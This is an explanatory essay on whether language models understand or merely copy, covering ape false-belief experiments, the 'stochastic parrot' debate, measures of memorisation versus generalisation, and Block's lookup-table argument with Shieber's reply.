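When a chimpanzee predicts that a rival will go for some food, it may understand that the rival can see the food. Or it may follow a rule about observable behaviour, such as that others approach food when their eyes are open and their bodies face it. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour from the chimpanzee, and researchers have spent decades looking for a test that distinguishes them.

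The sceptical view was once standard. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) recount that after chimpanzees failed a series of tests, researchers concluded that they predict actions from past experience without understanding anyone's psychological states. *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016) then reported a test that apes passed. The apes watched a video in which an actor saw someone hide an object and then left. The object disappeared while he was away. When he returned, apes of three species tended to look at the place where he wrongly believed it was.

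Sceptics could explain this with a rule that agents search for things where they last saw them. A helping experiment gave evidence against another simple rule, about ignorance. In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann et al., 2017), an experimenter tried to open a box. If he wrongly believed that his object was in it, the apes chose the other box, where the object really was, more often than chance. If he didn't know where the object was, they chose at chance.

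In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed a more direct test, known as the goggles test. An animal first handles a new object that is either see-through or opaque, though the two versions look the same from a distance. It then watches someone else use the object. That person's behaviour doesn't reveal whether he can see, so the animal has to judge from its own experience with the object. Chimpanzees failed some versions of the test. For instance, they did not prefer to beg from a person in a see-through visor over one in an opaque visor. They did better when competing for food. In *The goggles experiment*, by Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), they preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew to be opaque over one that looked the same but that they had previously seen through.

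In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent’s action*, combined the goggles test with the false-belief video. They assigned 47 apes (29 chimpanzees, 14 bonobos and four orangutans) at random to two groups. For about five minutes, an experimenter showed each ape objects and food beside and then behind a cloth-covered barrier. The barrier was opaque for 23 apes and see-through at close range for the other 24. On a later day, after a short reminder, every ape watched the same video:

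1. A man watches Kong, a character in an ape costume, hide an object in one of two boxes.
2. The man hides behind the barrier.
3. Kong moves the object to the other box, then takes it out and leaves with it.
4. The man comes back and reaches between the two boxes for six seconds.

An ape that expects the man to be mistaken should look at the original box, called the target. Kano and colleagues scored each ape as

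(time on target − time on other box) / (time on target + time on other box)

so three seconds on the target and one on the other box would give 0.5. The 17 apes that looked at neither box had no score. Of the remaining 30, the 13 in the opaque group favoured the target more than the 17 in the see-through group did (p = 0.033). The opaque group also looked at the target more than chance would predict (p = 0.019), and the see-through group did not (p = 0.42). The box that an ape looked at first did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.46).

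The evidence is moderate. If the barrier had made no difference, two independent measures would still have given the team a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. But the team had predicted the direction of the result, and looking time had been the more consistent measure in earlier studies. The team also changed the barrier during the project because the black version frightened one chimpanzee and was hard to see through. It analysed only the trials with white barriers. Apes in both groups paid similar attention to Kong's movements, which counts against the explanation that one group missed them.

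The old rule, that agents search where they last saw things, cannot easily explain the result, since both groups saw the man do the same things. But a sceptic can revise the rule. The apes may have learned whether this barrier blocks a line of sight, and then applied a rule that agents search the last place to which they had a clear line of sight. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they cite an experiment with mirrors as evidence against it. They also allow for a middle position, in which apes track where someone last encountered an object without representing a belief. To test that, they suggest giving apes cases in which someone is wrong about what an object is rather than where it is.

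The sceptic's rule now involves another individual's line of sight, a hidden property of a barrier, and the ape's own experience as a guide to how that barrier affects somebody else, so it is no longer obviously simpler than the idea that apes know what others can see. The revised rule is still a real hypothesis, because it can fail further tests. This kind of experiment can also give a negative result, and *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs did not pass a similar one. The dispute has moved forward only because each side described a mechanism precisely enough to be tested.

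### What "stochastic parrot" claims

For language models, the best-known version of the humble presumption is the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance). Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced it in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to combine, without reference to meaning. In their view, the system has no intention to communicate and no model of the world or of its reader, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Readers find meaning in the text because they are used to finding it in what people write.

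This is not a claim that models repeat their training data word for word. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, has since written that the models are not designed to do that. People now use the phrase for several different claims, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

| Claim made under the name | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model only combines word sequences by how often they occur together | Internal steps that track the subject matter and affect the answer |
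| Its abilities collapse on unfamiliar problems | Success on problems unlike those in the training text |
| It can't revise its answers in the light of new information | Correct use of facts that appear only in the prompt |
| Its words have no connection to the things they name | Depends on whether a connection through other people's writing is enough |
| It has no goals or intentions of its own | Depends on what counts as a goal, then on how the system behaves over time |
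| It can't be answerable for what it says | Nothing about the mechanism, since this concerns its social role |

The first claim, that a model only stitches words together, is false as a complete account of current models. In the Dallas experiment, Haiku represented Texas as an intermediate step, which is hard to explain if the model only tracks which words tend to occur together. No such experiment could refute the last claim, that a model can't be held responsible, but it is a separate claim and doesn't support the first.

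Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the claim about words and things with a well-known thought experiment in a 2020 paper. Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies. Bender and Koller argued that however good the octopus gets, it will never know what the words mean, because it has never encountered the things on land that they refer to.

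Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, reply that most human knowledge is indirect too. People learn about distant places and past events from other people's words, which carry information because the people who wrote or spoke them had contact with the world, or relied on others who did. A model trained on such text could acquire knowledge in the same way. Gomes and Shyam claim only that learning from text does not rule out knowledge, not that any model has acquired it. They also note that a model's error in predicting text falls in a regular way as the model and its training data grow, but that this pattern does not reliably predict how well the model will do on tests of reasoning. Knowing that a model predicts the next token is therefore a poor guide to what it can or cannot do.

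### The mimicry trap

Gilestro argues that many sceptics hold language models to a standard they don't apply to humans. His essay exists in two versions with the same title and subtitle. They are drafts of one work, so they don't provide independent support for each other. The earlier version opens with Thomas Jefferson calling the poet Phillis Wheatley an "ape of genius". The later version drops that quotation and makes narrower claims.

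Wheatley was an enslaved African woman in Boston who wrote accomplished poetry in the classical style of the time. In 1772, printers refused to publish her poems because they didn't believe she had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that the poems were hers. Jefferson still denied that she was a poet. Gilestro argues that no poem could have changed Jefferson's mind, because he had decided beforehand what an African could be. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing only the form of the two arguments, and is not likening the wrongs done to enslaved people to anything at stake for AI.

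His "mimicry trap" has three parts: a prior commitment to the view that some entity lacks an ability, behaviour that would count as evidence of the ability in anyone else, and a habit of relabelling that behaviour as imitation to preserve the view. To detect the trap, he asks sceptics what would change their minds. Before seeing the result, they must name a test that someone could run and that would also count as evidence of the ability in a human or an animal.

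A 2017 bumblebee experiment that Gilestro describes meets these conditions. Bees watched a demonstrator move one of the further balls to a target for a reward, but when their turn came, they moved the closest one. A bee that merely repeated what it saw should have moved the ball that the demonstrator used, so imitation made a definite prediction, which failed.

Gilestro also states the trap mathematically. Suppose a sceptic accepts that a system behaves intelligently but says it lacks an essence, E, that real intelligence requires. Let B be the evidence from behaviour and M the evidence about mechanism. If E makes no difference to what anyone would observe, then

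P(B, M | E) = P(B, M | not E)

If the evidence is equally likely whether or not a model has E, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of such evidence can change the sceptic's confidence that E is missing. That is a fair objection to someone who denies that a model has "real understanding" but won't say what difference understanding would make. It doesn't apply to someone who says that a model copied an answer, because copying requires a source and makes success on sufficiently new problems unlikely.

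The charge of a double standard is weaker for training data. The earlier version of the essay treats complaints about test questions in the training data as exactly parallel to the dismissal of Wheatley because she had read books. But people hold humans to this standard too. Schools keep exam papers secret, and a student who has seen the answers gets no credit for a perfect score, although nobody objects to studying. The later version accepts much of this and criticises only people who dismiss every success as contamination without checking whether the questions were in the data.

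Gilestro says that blanket denial of intelligence in language models now needs its own evidence. He is right, but this was also true before the recent evidence came in. He then suggests that researchers ask which failures would justify "revising the default attribution downward", which replaces a default of no intelligence with a default of intelligence. If both views should meet the same standard of evidence, the new default is no better than the old one.

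### Arguments that explain the appearance away

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a behaviour is worthless as evidence because of what causes it. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, criticise a crude version that they call "just an X", such as "it is just autocomplete". The crude version makes much the same mistake as the Redescription Fallacy described earlier, like denying that a van Gogh is a picture because it is pigment suspended in oil.

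They also consider a stronger argument, which adds the premise that autocompletion fully explains everything the system does. They object that nobody knows how to establish this premise, and that it assumes what it should prove. If "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands them, and if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed that there is no understanding to explain. The first objection is sound, but both sides can avoid the circularity raised in the second by agreeing on a neutral description of the behaviour, such as "it gave the correct answer to 70 of these 100 problems", and then comparing how well their explanations predict it.

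In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of argument from a model's history or workings. In the first, a mental explanation is unnecessary because training already accounts for the behaviour. In the second, it is ruled out because the system has the wrong history or construction for the mental state in question. Bender and colleagues' point that a model has never shared thoughts with a listener is of the second kind. It depends on the premise that only a history of sharing thoughts can produce understanding, which a model's output can't establish.

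Grzankowski and colleagues argue that a debunking explanation makes a mental explanation superfluous only if the two compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and the debunking explanation is better. "It was trained to predict the next token" often doesn't compete with a mental explanation. For example, a model could predict the next token in "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" by drawing the inference. Parsimony decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. "It multiplies matrices" fits any output, so it doesn't predict what the model will get right, whereas the hypothesis that the model can follow other people's beliefs at least predicts success on other tasks that require this.

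But the conditions can be met. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that training on people's descriptions of their experiences is plausibly a complete explanation of why a model produces such descriptions, and that this explanation competes with the claim that the model has experiences of its own.

### The sceptic's best case

That concession contains the strongest argument for treating models differently from animals. A model trained on human text is likely to produce human-like output whatever its mechanism, so the output is weaker evidence about that mechanism than the same behaviour would be in an animal. An ape that anticipates a person's mistake, for example, cannot have learned to do so from written descriptions of people doing it.

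*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the Sally–Anne task, a standard false-belief test for children. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. The child is asked where Sally will think it is. The following probabilities are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

| Result | Probability if the subject tracks what others know | Probability if it doesn't | Confidence in tracking afterwards |
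|---|---|---|---|
| An ape passes a comparable test | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| A model passes the standard story | 0.98 | 0.93 | 51% |
| A model passes a story in which Sally secretly watches Anne | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| The same, if such variants are common in the training text | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |

The same standard applies in every row, but the results carry different weight because a model that doesn't track beliefs has another way to produce the right answer. Gilestro's demand for consistency is therefore reasonable if it means weighing evidence by the same rule, but not if it means giving the same behaviour the same weight regardless of its history.

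Haiku's mistaken report that it had added by carrying the 1 is a real example. People who explain addition in writing usually mention carrying, so the model was likely to mention it whichever method it used. Gilestro's example of news credibility is open to a similar doubt. In a 2025 study by Edoardo Loru and colleagues, six models agreed with expert ratings of news sources 85 to 97 per cent of the time, while human non-experts performed at chance. Gilestro complains that the study treated the models' better performance as an illusion of knowledge. But people often discuss the reputations of news outlets online, and a model could have picked up those verdicts without being able to assess unfamiliar sources, which would be a better test.

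Gilestro isolates the influence of a model's history by imagining the same language model arriving on an alien probe, with nothing known about how it was made. He thinks many people would then be more willing to call it intelligent, though he grants that the history is real evidence. But they would have a strong clue to that history, because an alien machine that wrote fluent English and knew the Sally–Anne story would almost certainly have learned from human text.

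This argument brings the likelihood ratio for familiar, human-like output close to 1, so such output supports neither side. It does not establish that the model copies. It also does little to weaken evidence from answers that the training text made unlikely, or from experiments that change a model's internal activity. However, a learner that memorises can sometimes look as if it has found a general rule.

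Those who credit models with reasoning can protect their view in the same way as the sceptics Gilestro criticises. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss a riddle in which a surgeon says of an injured boy, "that boy is my son". The traditional answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models have given this answer even when the story was changed to say that the surgeon was a man. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people answering "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's. The comparison is fair, since people who make this mistake can still reason. But if defenders count every success as reasoning and excuse every failure as a human-like lapse, no result could count against their view. Cappelen and Dever go too far when they call it a fallacy to treat poor performance as evidence that an ability is missing. Poor performance is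 seldom conclusive, but it is evidence, because a model that reasons should fail less often than one that doesn't.

An excuse for a failure should therefore yield a testable prediction. Earlier models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Their defenders, including Gilestro and Grzankowski and colleagues, explained that the models receive words as tokens and not as separate letters. If that is the reason, the same model should do much better when the letters have spaces between them. If it still miscounts, the excuse fails, and the original error is evidence against the model's ability to count.

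## Copying, memorising and generalising defined

People who say that a language model "copies" may mean that it repeats its prompt, reproduces its training data, produces output that depends on a particular document, tends to output whatever is most common in its training data, or answers new questions by analogy with old ones. Evidence for one of these claims can be irrelevant to another, or even count against it.

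### Repeating the prompt and reciting the training data

Copying from the prompt means repeating text that is in the model's current input. If someone pastes in a contract and asks for the third clause, the model can copy it even if the contract was not in its training data. Models acquire this ability early. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier work on induction heads, which form abruptly early in training. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. Tests for memorisation have to exclude this kind of copying, so *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) leaves out any prompt that already contains the first eight tokens of the expected continuation.

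Verbatim reproduction means that the output matches a stretch of the training data word for word. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2026), in *Guess or Recall?*, use a common criterion for it. A passage is "32-extractable" if the model, given its first 32 tokens and always choosing the most probable next token, produces the next 32 exactly. The test is cheap, but it only establishes a match. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, use Bayes' theorem to explain why a match can occur without memorisation. If p is the opening of a passage and s is its continuation, then

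P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

This probability can be high because s is specifically associated with p, as a phone number is with its owner's name. It can also be high because P(s) is high, meaning s is a likely continuation of many openings. For example, a model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because that is a common placeholder name, even if the exact sentence is in its training data.

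Tiwari and colleagues count a passage s as memorised only if P(s | p), its probability after the opening p, exceeds one threshold and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) exceeds another. They estimate P(s) by averaging the probability of s after many openings drawn at random from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that earlier criteria would have labelled as memorised failed this test.

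Some passages that pass the test may not be memorised either, because the test rules out text that is common everywhere but not text that a model can work out from the opening. Suppose "36 + 59 = 95" is in the training data. "95" is very probable after "36 + 59 =" and improbable after a random opening, so the ratio is large even for a model that works out the sum.

### Counterfactual memorisation

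Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that had a document in their training data with models that did not. Let S be a random subset of the available documents, A(S) the model that results from training on S, and M(A(S), x) that model's performance on a document x. Then

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x is in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x is not in S]

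where E is the average over many training runs. The performance measure is the share of the document's tokens that the model predicts correctly from the tokens before them.

Suppose models trained on a 200-token news report predict 140 of its tokens correctly on average, and models trained without it predict 80. The report's score is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. Suppose the figures for a legal notice of the same length are 190 and 186. Its score is only 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02, although the models predict the notice much better than they predict the report.

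Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections. Each model received a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. In the news collection, an announcement written entirely in capital letters scored 0.65. Two reports on share options, which differed in little more than the company names, dates and prices, scored 0.036 each. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score tended to fall as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39), because a model trained without one copy still trains on the others.

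Extraction and counterfactual memorisation can therefore give opposite answers:

| Case | Can the model recite it? | Does removing this one document make much difference? |
|---|---|---|
| A software licence that appears on thousands of pages | Yes | No |
| A phone number that appears in one document, which the model has learned | Yes | Yes |
| A list that counts upwards by one | Yes | No |
| An unusual news report that the model predicts better for having seen it, but not perfectly | No | Yes |

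To find out whether a model has memorised the licence at all, an investigator would have to remove every copy, not just one.

The same comparison gives an exact meaning to the claim that an output came from a particular document. Zhang and colleagues define the influence of x on another text as the change in performance on that text when x is in the training data. For example, training on one news agency report about a book by former Pope Benedict raised the models' accuracy on an almost identical report from another website by 12 percentage points.

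Measuring counterfactual memorisation requires training hundreds of models. Those in this experiment had about 112 million parameters each, and repeating it with a large commercial model would be impractical. Tiwari and colleagues offer their ratio as a substitute that needs much less computation. On 50 passages in a small model, the ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, so the two measures agree fairly closely but may differ on individual passages.

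### Following the frequencies in the training data

A model could also depend heavily on its training data without reciting any passage, by giving higher probability to answers that the data associates with the question more often. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, call this distributional memorisation and measure it in three steps:

1. They find pairs of related phrases, one in the question and one in the correct answer.
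2. They count the training documents that contain both phrases and divide by the count for the question phrase. This gives the probability of the answer phrase according to the data alone.
3. They compare these probabilities with the model's own, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the phrase pairs in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

They applied this to Pythia, a family of research models with public training data and up to 12 billion parameters.

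| Task | Correlation with the training data | What happens in larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | The strongest, above 0.35 | It rises |
| Exam questions that mainly need knowledge (part of MMLU) | Above 0.25 | It falls |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (the rest of MMLU) | Weaker on the whole | It falls |
| Translation (WMT) | Not statistically significant | Translations contain more phrase pairs that are absent from the training data |
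| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | Not statistically significant | The model's ranking and the data's ranking disagree more |

Wang and colleagues conclude that memorisation matters most for recalling facts and generalisation matters most for reasoning. A separate estimate of how much individual training documents influenced the answers supports the conclusion about facts, because the estimated influence was largest for trivia, followed by exam questions and then translation.

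The evidence about reasoning is weaker. Wang and colleagues define distributional generalisation as the opposite of distributional memorisation, so a model that produced nonsense would also count as generalising. This seriously weakens the mathematics result, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 per cent of the problems. A high correlation is also ambiguous. Wang and colleagues note that models may do better on questions with more related training text either because they memorise more of it or because it gives them more to generalise from.

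### Answering by similarity to stored examples

Another way to depend on training data is to store examples and answer a new question by blending the answers to the most similar ones. If the stored examples are questions x₁, x₂ and so on with answers y₁, y₂ and so on, a simple version is

answer to x = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where each weight w is the similarity between x and that stored question. Suppose an adder has stored 36 + 58 = 94 and 36 + 60 = 96, and weights them equally when it receives 36 + 59. It returns 95, which is correct, although it has never seen that sum and has no procedure for adding. If its largest stored sum is 99 + 99 = 198, however, no blend of its answers can reach 843, the answer to 368 + 475. Psychologists call such systems exemplar models, and simulated ones can behave as if they had learned a rule.

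If a language model works this way, it should make mistakes on questions that look like famous ones but have different answers. Models do make such mistakes, as with the altered riddle about the surgeon. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an essay reviewing research on the subject, points out that a model could tend to give stored answers to questions that resemble famous puzzles and still use a general method everywhere else.

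### Degrees of generalisation

"It generalises" is just as vague unless the speaker says how far the new cases are from the training data. The least demanding kind of generalisation is to new items of a known type. In *Reason to Rote*, for instance, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and tested it on 10,000 others from the same range. A model that adds by blending stored answers might pass such a test if it had stored enough examples close to each new sum.

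Handling new combinations of familiar parts is harder. Du and colleagues also trained models on invented facts, such as that Drew mentors Adam and that Drew has a crush on Helen. They then asked two-part questions that were not in the training data, such as who Adam's mentor has a crush on. To answer, a model has to connect the two facts rather than recall a stored answer. Success also depends on what else was in the training data. Biderman and colleagues cite several studies in which models could systematically combine only concepts that had appeared in a variety of contexts.

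A model may also have to apply a new rule. A prompt might define a ⊕ b as adding a and b and then reversing the digits of the sum, so that 27 ⊕ 64 is 19. If no training example used this operation, the model has to get the rule from the prompt. Even then, someone could call the rule a new combination of two familiar operations, adding and reversing. How far a model has generalised therefore depends on how someone describes its training data, so two people can disagree about the same success.

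### Learning false sums and still adding correctly

A model can both memorise and generalise, although the two are often treated as rivals. Du and colleagues describe a model that has memorised the false equation 42 + 58 = 137 and still answers 87 + 19 correctly with 106. They produced this behaviour in a small model trained on four-digit sums, 5 per cent of which had false answers. Every digit of a false answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true one, so correct addition could not help the model to reproduce it. By the end of training, the model almost always gave the false answers it had been taught and almost always answered new sums correctly. Du and colleagues concentrated on the first digit of each answer, because the model could usually complete a correct answer once it had that digit.

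Early in training, the model gave the correct answers even to sums it had been shown with false answers. At step 4,000 it did so almost every time, although it had never seen those correct answers. It began to give the false answers only after about step 5,000.

The correct answers remained in the model's internal activity. Du and colleagues decoded the activity at each layer as if it were the model's final output. For the falsely labelled sums, the third of the four layers gave the correct first digit about half the time and the memorised one about a tenth of the time. The last layer almost always gave the memorised digit.

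The model trained on invented facts had also memorised some false answers. When the team removed the information about the linking person, such as Drew, from the model's activity, the model became worse at giving those false answers. Simply looking up a false answer wouldn't require that information, so the result suggests that the model's recall of the false answers depended partly on the steps that lead to the true ones.

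These were small models trained on artificial tasks. Du and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation would collapse if enough of the answers were false. They also point out that memorisation sometimes comes first, as it did in the network that learned clock arithmetic. But the experiment shows that a model can memorise some answers and also learn a general method. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* explains how memorising can help a model generalise. A penguin is unlike most birds, and a learner that stores it as an exception doesn't have to distort what it has learned about the rest.

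### Recited text that is partly guessed

Reciting real text also draws on general ability. Huang and colleagues continued training partly trained Pythia models, both with and without new passages inserted. The passages came from web pages published after the original training data ended. Models taken from a later stage of training, which were better at predicting text in general, memorised longer stretches. The models also usually memorised ordinary passages better than the same tokens in a random order. If a model only looked up each passage by a unique label, word order should not have helped.

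The researchers then replaced the model's activity at the opening words of a memorised passage with activity from unrelated text. This changed only some of the later tokens. In the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book, the Dursleys are "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depended on the model's activity at the start of the sentence, but "you" did not, presumably because it is likely to follow "thank" in any text. The model had recalled part of the sentence and predicted the rest as it would predict any English. Huang and colleagues also tested methods for making models unlearn a passage, which often failed to remove the text and made the models worse at language in general.

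Sometimes a model recites a passage without having memorised it. Huang and colleagues examined the rarest passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could reproduce. About half followed a template, with the variable content usually given in the prompt. Others were slight variants of more common text, followed a pattern such as a number sequence, or combined frequent patterns as the prompt specified. In some cases, a version of the model saved before it was trained on the passage could already produce it, so the model had not learned to do so from the passage itself. In a direct test, the model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of a new passage after seeing it once. Larger models may retain more, so this figure does not necessarily apply to the commercial models of 2026.

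Dentan and colleagues separate the 32-extractable passages into "guess" and "recall". A guessed passage continues a count or a template, or repeats so much of the opening that about half or more of the continuation is predictable. One example is nearly identical lines of code in which the numbers go up by one. The remaining passages, such as part of a news article that occurred 783 times in the training data, count as recalled. They report that a significant proportion of extractable passages are guesses.

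They also trained a classifier to sort passages using only the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token position draws on earlier ones. It scored at least 89 per cent on each of the three classes (guessed, recalled and not memorised), on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. With an older four-class scheme, the score for the worst class was only 65 per cent. Lower layers mattered most for recognising guesses, and the last layers for recognising recall. This is some evidence for two mechanisms, but repeated text leaves a visible pattern in attention weights, so the classifier may partly have detected repetition in the text itself.

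Huang and colleagues found that recall is entangled with general ability, but the importance of the last layers also suggests that the two may be easier to separate than they thought. Dentan and colleagues cite an experiment in which switching off attention in the highest layers reduced recitation but preserved performance. Both teams worked with Pythia models, so their results may not hold for other models.

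### An exact limit on what a grammar can explain

In an artificial language, researchers can calculate how well a model could predict a sentence without remembering it. For *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented one with 60 words, divided into six categories of ten. A sentence has one word from each of the categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and a word from category U at the beginning or the end. This allows 2,000,000 sentences. The team trained models on half of the possible ABCDE sequences, with every U word in both positions, and tested them on sequences left out of training. Every word appeared in training, so this was a test of new combinations.

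The team measured a sentence's improbability in bits, as −log₂ of the probability the model gave it. A probability of 1/2 is 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 is 3 bits. A model that has learned nothing gives each of the 60 words the same chance in each of the six positions, so a sentence takes 6 × log₂ 60 = 35.44 bits. A model that has learned the grammar completely, but not which sentences were in its training data, gives all 2,000,000 grammatical sentences the same probability, so a sentence takes log₂ 2,000,000 = 20.93 bits. Its score is the difference, 20.93 − 35.44 = −14.51 bits.

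If a model's average score on its training sentences is clearly below −14.51, it must have information about which sentences those were. The probabilities of all possible sentences can't add up to more than 1, so the average score over the whole language can't be lower than −14.51. A model can score below −14.51 on the training sentences only by making the other sentences less probable.

A model that had memorised the entire training set, and gave each of its 1,000,000 sentences an equal probability, would need log₂ 1,000,000 = 19.93 bits per sentence. Its score would be −15.51. Perfect memory saves only one bit per sentence because it halves the number of possibilities. Improving the score on the training sentences by half a bit would worsen the average score on sentences outside the training set by at least 0.77 bits.

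Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott trained models of three sizes. In all three, the scores for training and held-out sentences at first fell together towards −14.51, as they should if the models were learning the grammar. The smallest model's scores stayed close to that figure. In the two larger models, the training score later dropped below it while the held-out score rose, and the gap was widest in the largest model. By the end, the largest model gave almost every training sentence a higher probability than a typical held-out one.

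The researchers conclude that memorisation eventually damaged generalisation. The rising score for held-out sentences does not establish this, because a model with perfect knowledge of both the grammar and the training set would also give those sentences very low probabilities. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, with an artificial language in which a word from category M was always followed by a word from category N. Late in training, the larger models became less confident that an N word would follow an M word in held-out sentences. Memorising particular pairs would not have reduced this confidence if the models had retained the rule, because every memorised pair also follows it.

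This late damage may be uncommon in practice. In the experiment with 60 words, the models went through the same million sentences about 128 times. Zhang and colleagues note that developers usually make fewer passes through very large datasets.

The figure of −14.51 is exact because the researchers wrote the grammar and chose the probabilities. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for English. Suppose one model needs 60 bits to predict a paragraph from a novel and another needs 40. The second model may have memorised the paragraph, or it may just be better at predicting English. To tell which, someone would need to know how well a model could predict the paragraph without having seen it.

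Du and colleagues avoided this problem by making the false answers arbitrary, so that no rule could predict them. With ordinary text, researchers have to estimate the missing figure. They can train other models without the passage, as Zhang and colleagues did, or run a matched comparison with text that they know was not in the training data.

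## When behaviour can and cannot tell two mechanisms apart

The table adder, the carrying adder and the estimating adder all return the same sum for any two numbers from 0 to 99. Someone who sees only those sums can't tell which adder produced them, no matter how many they see. This is called underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits more than one mechanism. Some systems provably give the same output for every possible input but compute it differently, and no behavioural test can tell them apart. More often, two mechanisms agree only on the inputs that somebody has tried, or one of them would need more memory than any real system has.

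### A machine that looks up its replies

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that converses without working anything out. He was discussing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Block asked whether the capacity to pass such tests is enough for intelligence, by which he meant the possession of thought or reason. His argument has four premises:

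1. There are only finitely many sequences of sentences that a person could type in an hour.
2. A large team with enough time and money could therefore list every hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine that stores the list can reply sensibly to anything. It finds the stored conversations that begin exactly as the current one has, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it.
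4. This machine is not intelligent, because its programmers thought of every reply before the conversation began.

Block concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, not only on its capacity to give sensible ones. His argument doesn't depend on the test lasting an hour, since a longer test only requires a longer list. The machine only works if the test has some maximum length, but Block points out that people have a limit too, because they die.

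A defender of the Turing test would want to reject the fourth premise. Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and supports this with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves in his game against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he is good at chess. Block doesn't require an intelligent system to work as humans do, and says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians who process information quite differently from us are intelligent. His argument excludes a system that only plays back other people's replies.

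Even for someone with no interest in defining intelligence, the example shows that a conversation, like a list of correct sums, may not reveal the mechanism that produced it.

### How much it would have to store

Block considered the objection that his machine would be impossibly large. He used the psychologist George Miller's estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposed, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one coherent counterexample refutes such a claim however impractical it would be to build.

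That reply doesn't help someone who says that an actual language model works from a table, because the model has to fit inside a data centre. A table with a reply to every possible 20-word question from a vocabulary of 1,000 words needs 1,000^20 = 10^60 entries. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, so even at one entry per atom the table would take up ten billion Earths. This count is too high, because most of those strings are gibberish and could share one puzzled reply. By Miller's estimate, 10^30 of them are sentences, which would fit into the Earth at one per atom, though not into any computer. But a table that covers conversations with two such questions would again need 10^60 entries.

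Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses this kind of count to reply to Block. He argues that passing the Turing test can rule out the lookup machine if there is some limit on storage. He agrees that the machine is conceivable, and he doesn't claim that passing the test establishes intelligence.

A judge can try only a few of the possible conversations, so Shieber first has to show that success on a sample is evidence of a general capacity. He compares this to estimating how much of a dartboard is red by throwing darts at it at random. Suppose a machine can handle at most half of all possible conversations, and the judge draws k of them at random. The probability that the machine handles more than three quarters of the sample is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that does this well therefore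 almost certainly has a general capacity, so if it works from a table, the table must cover a large share of all possible conversations.

Shieber then estimates how large a table the universe could hold. If each bit takes up the smallest volume physics allows, the universe has room for about 10^184 bits, which he rounds up to 10^200. He also uses Claude Shannon's estimate that English carries about one bit per character, or five per word. At that rate, there are in effect about 2^n different texts of n characters, and this number exceeds 10^200 when n is about 670. A conversation of some 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak, is therefore too long for any table that could fit in the universe.

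| Storage available | Bits | Length of text at which a complete table no longer fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weights of Llama 3.1 70B (140 gigabytes) | 10^12 | 40 characters, or 8 words |
| The universe, on a stricter physical limit | 10^120 | 400 characters, or 80 words |
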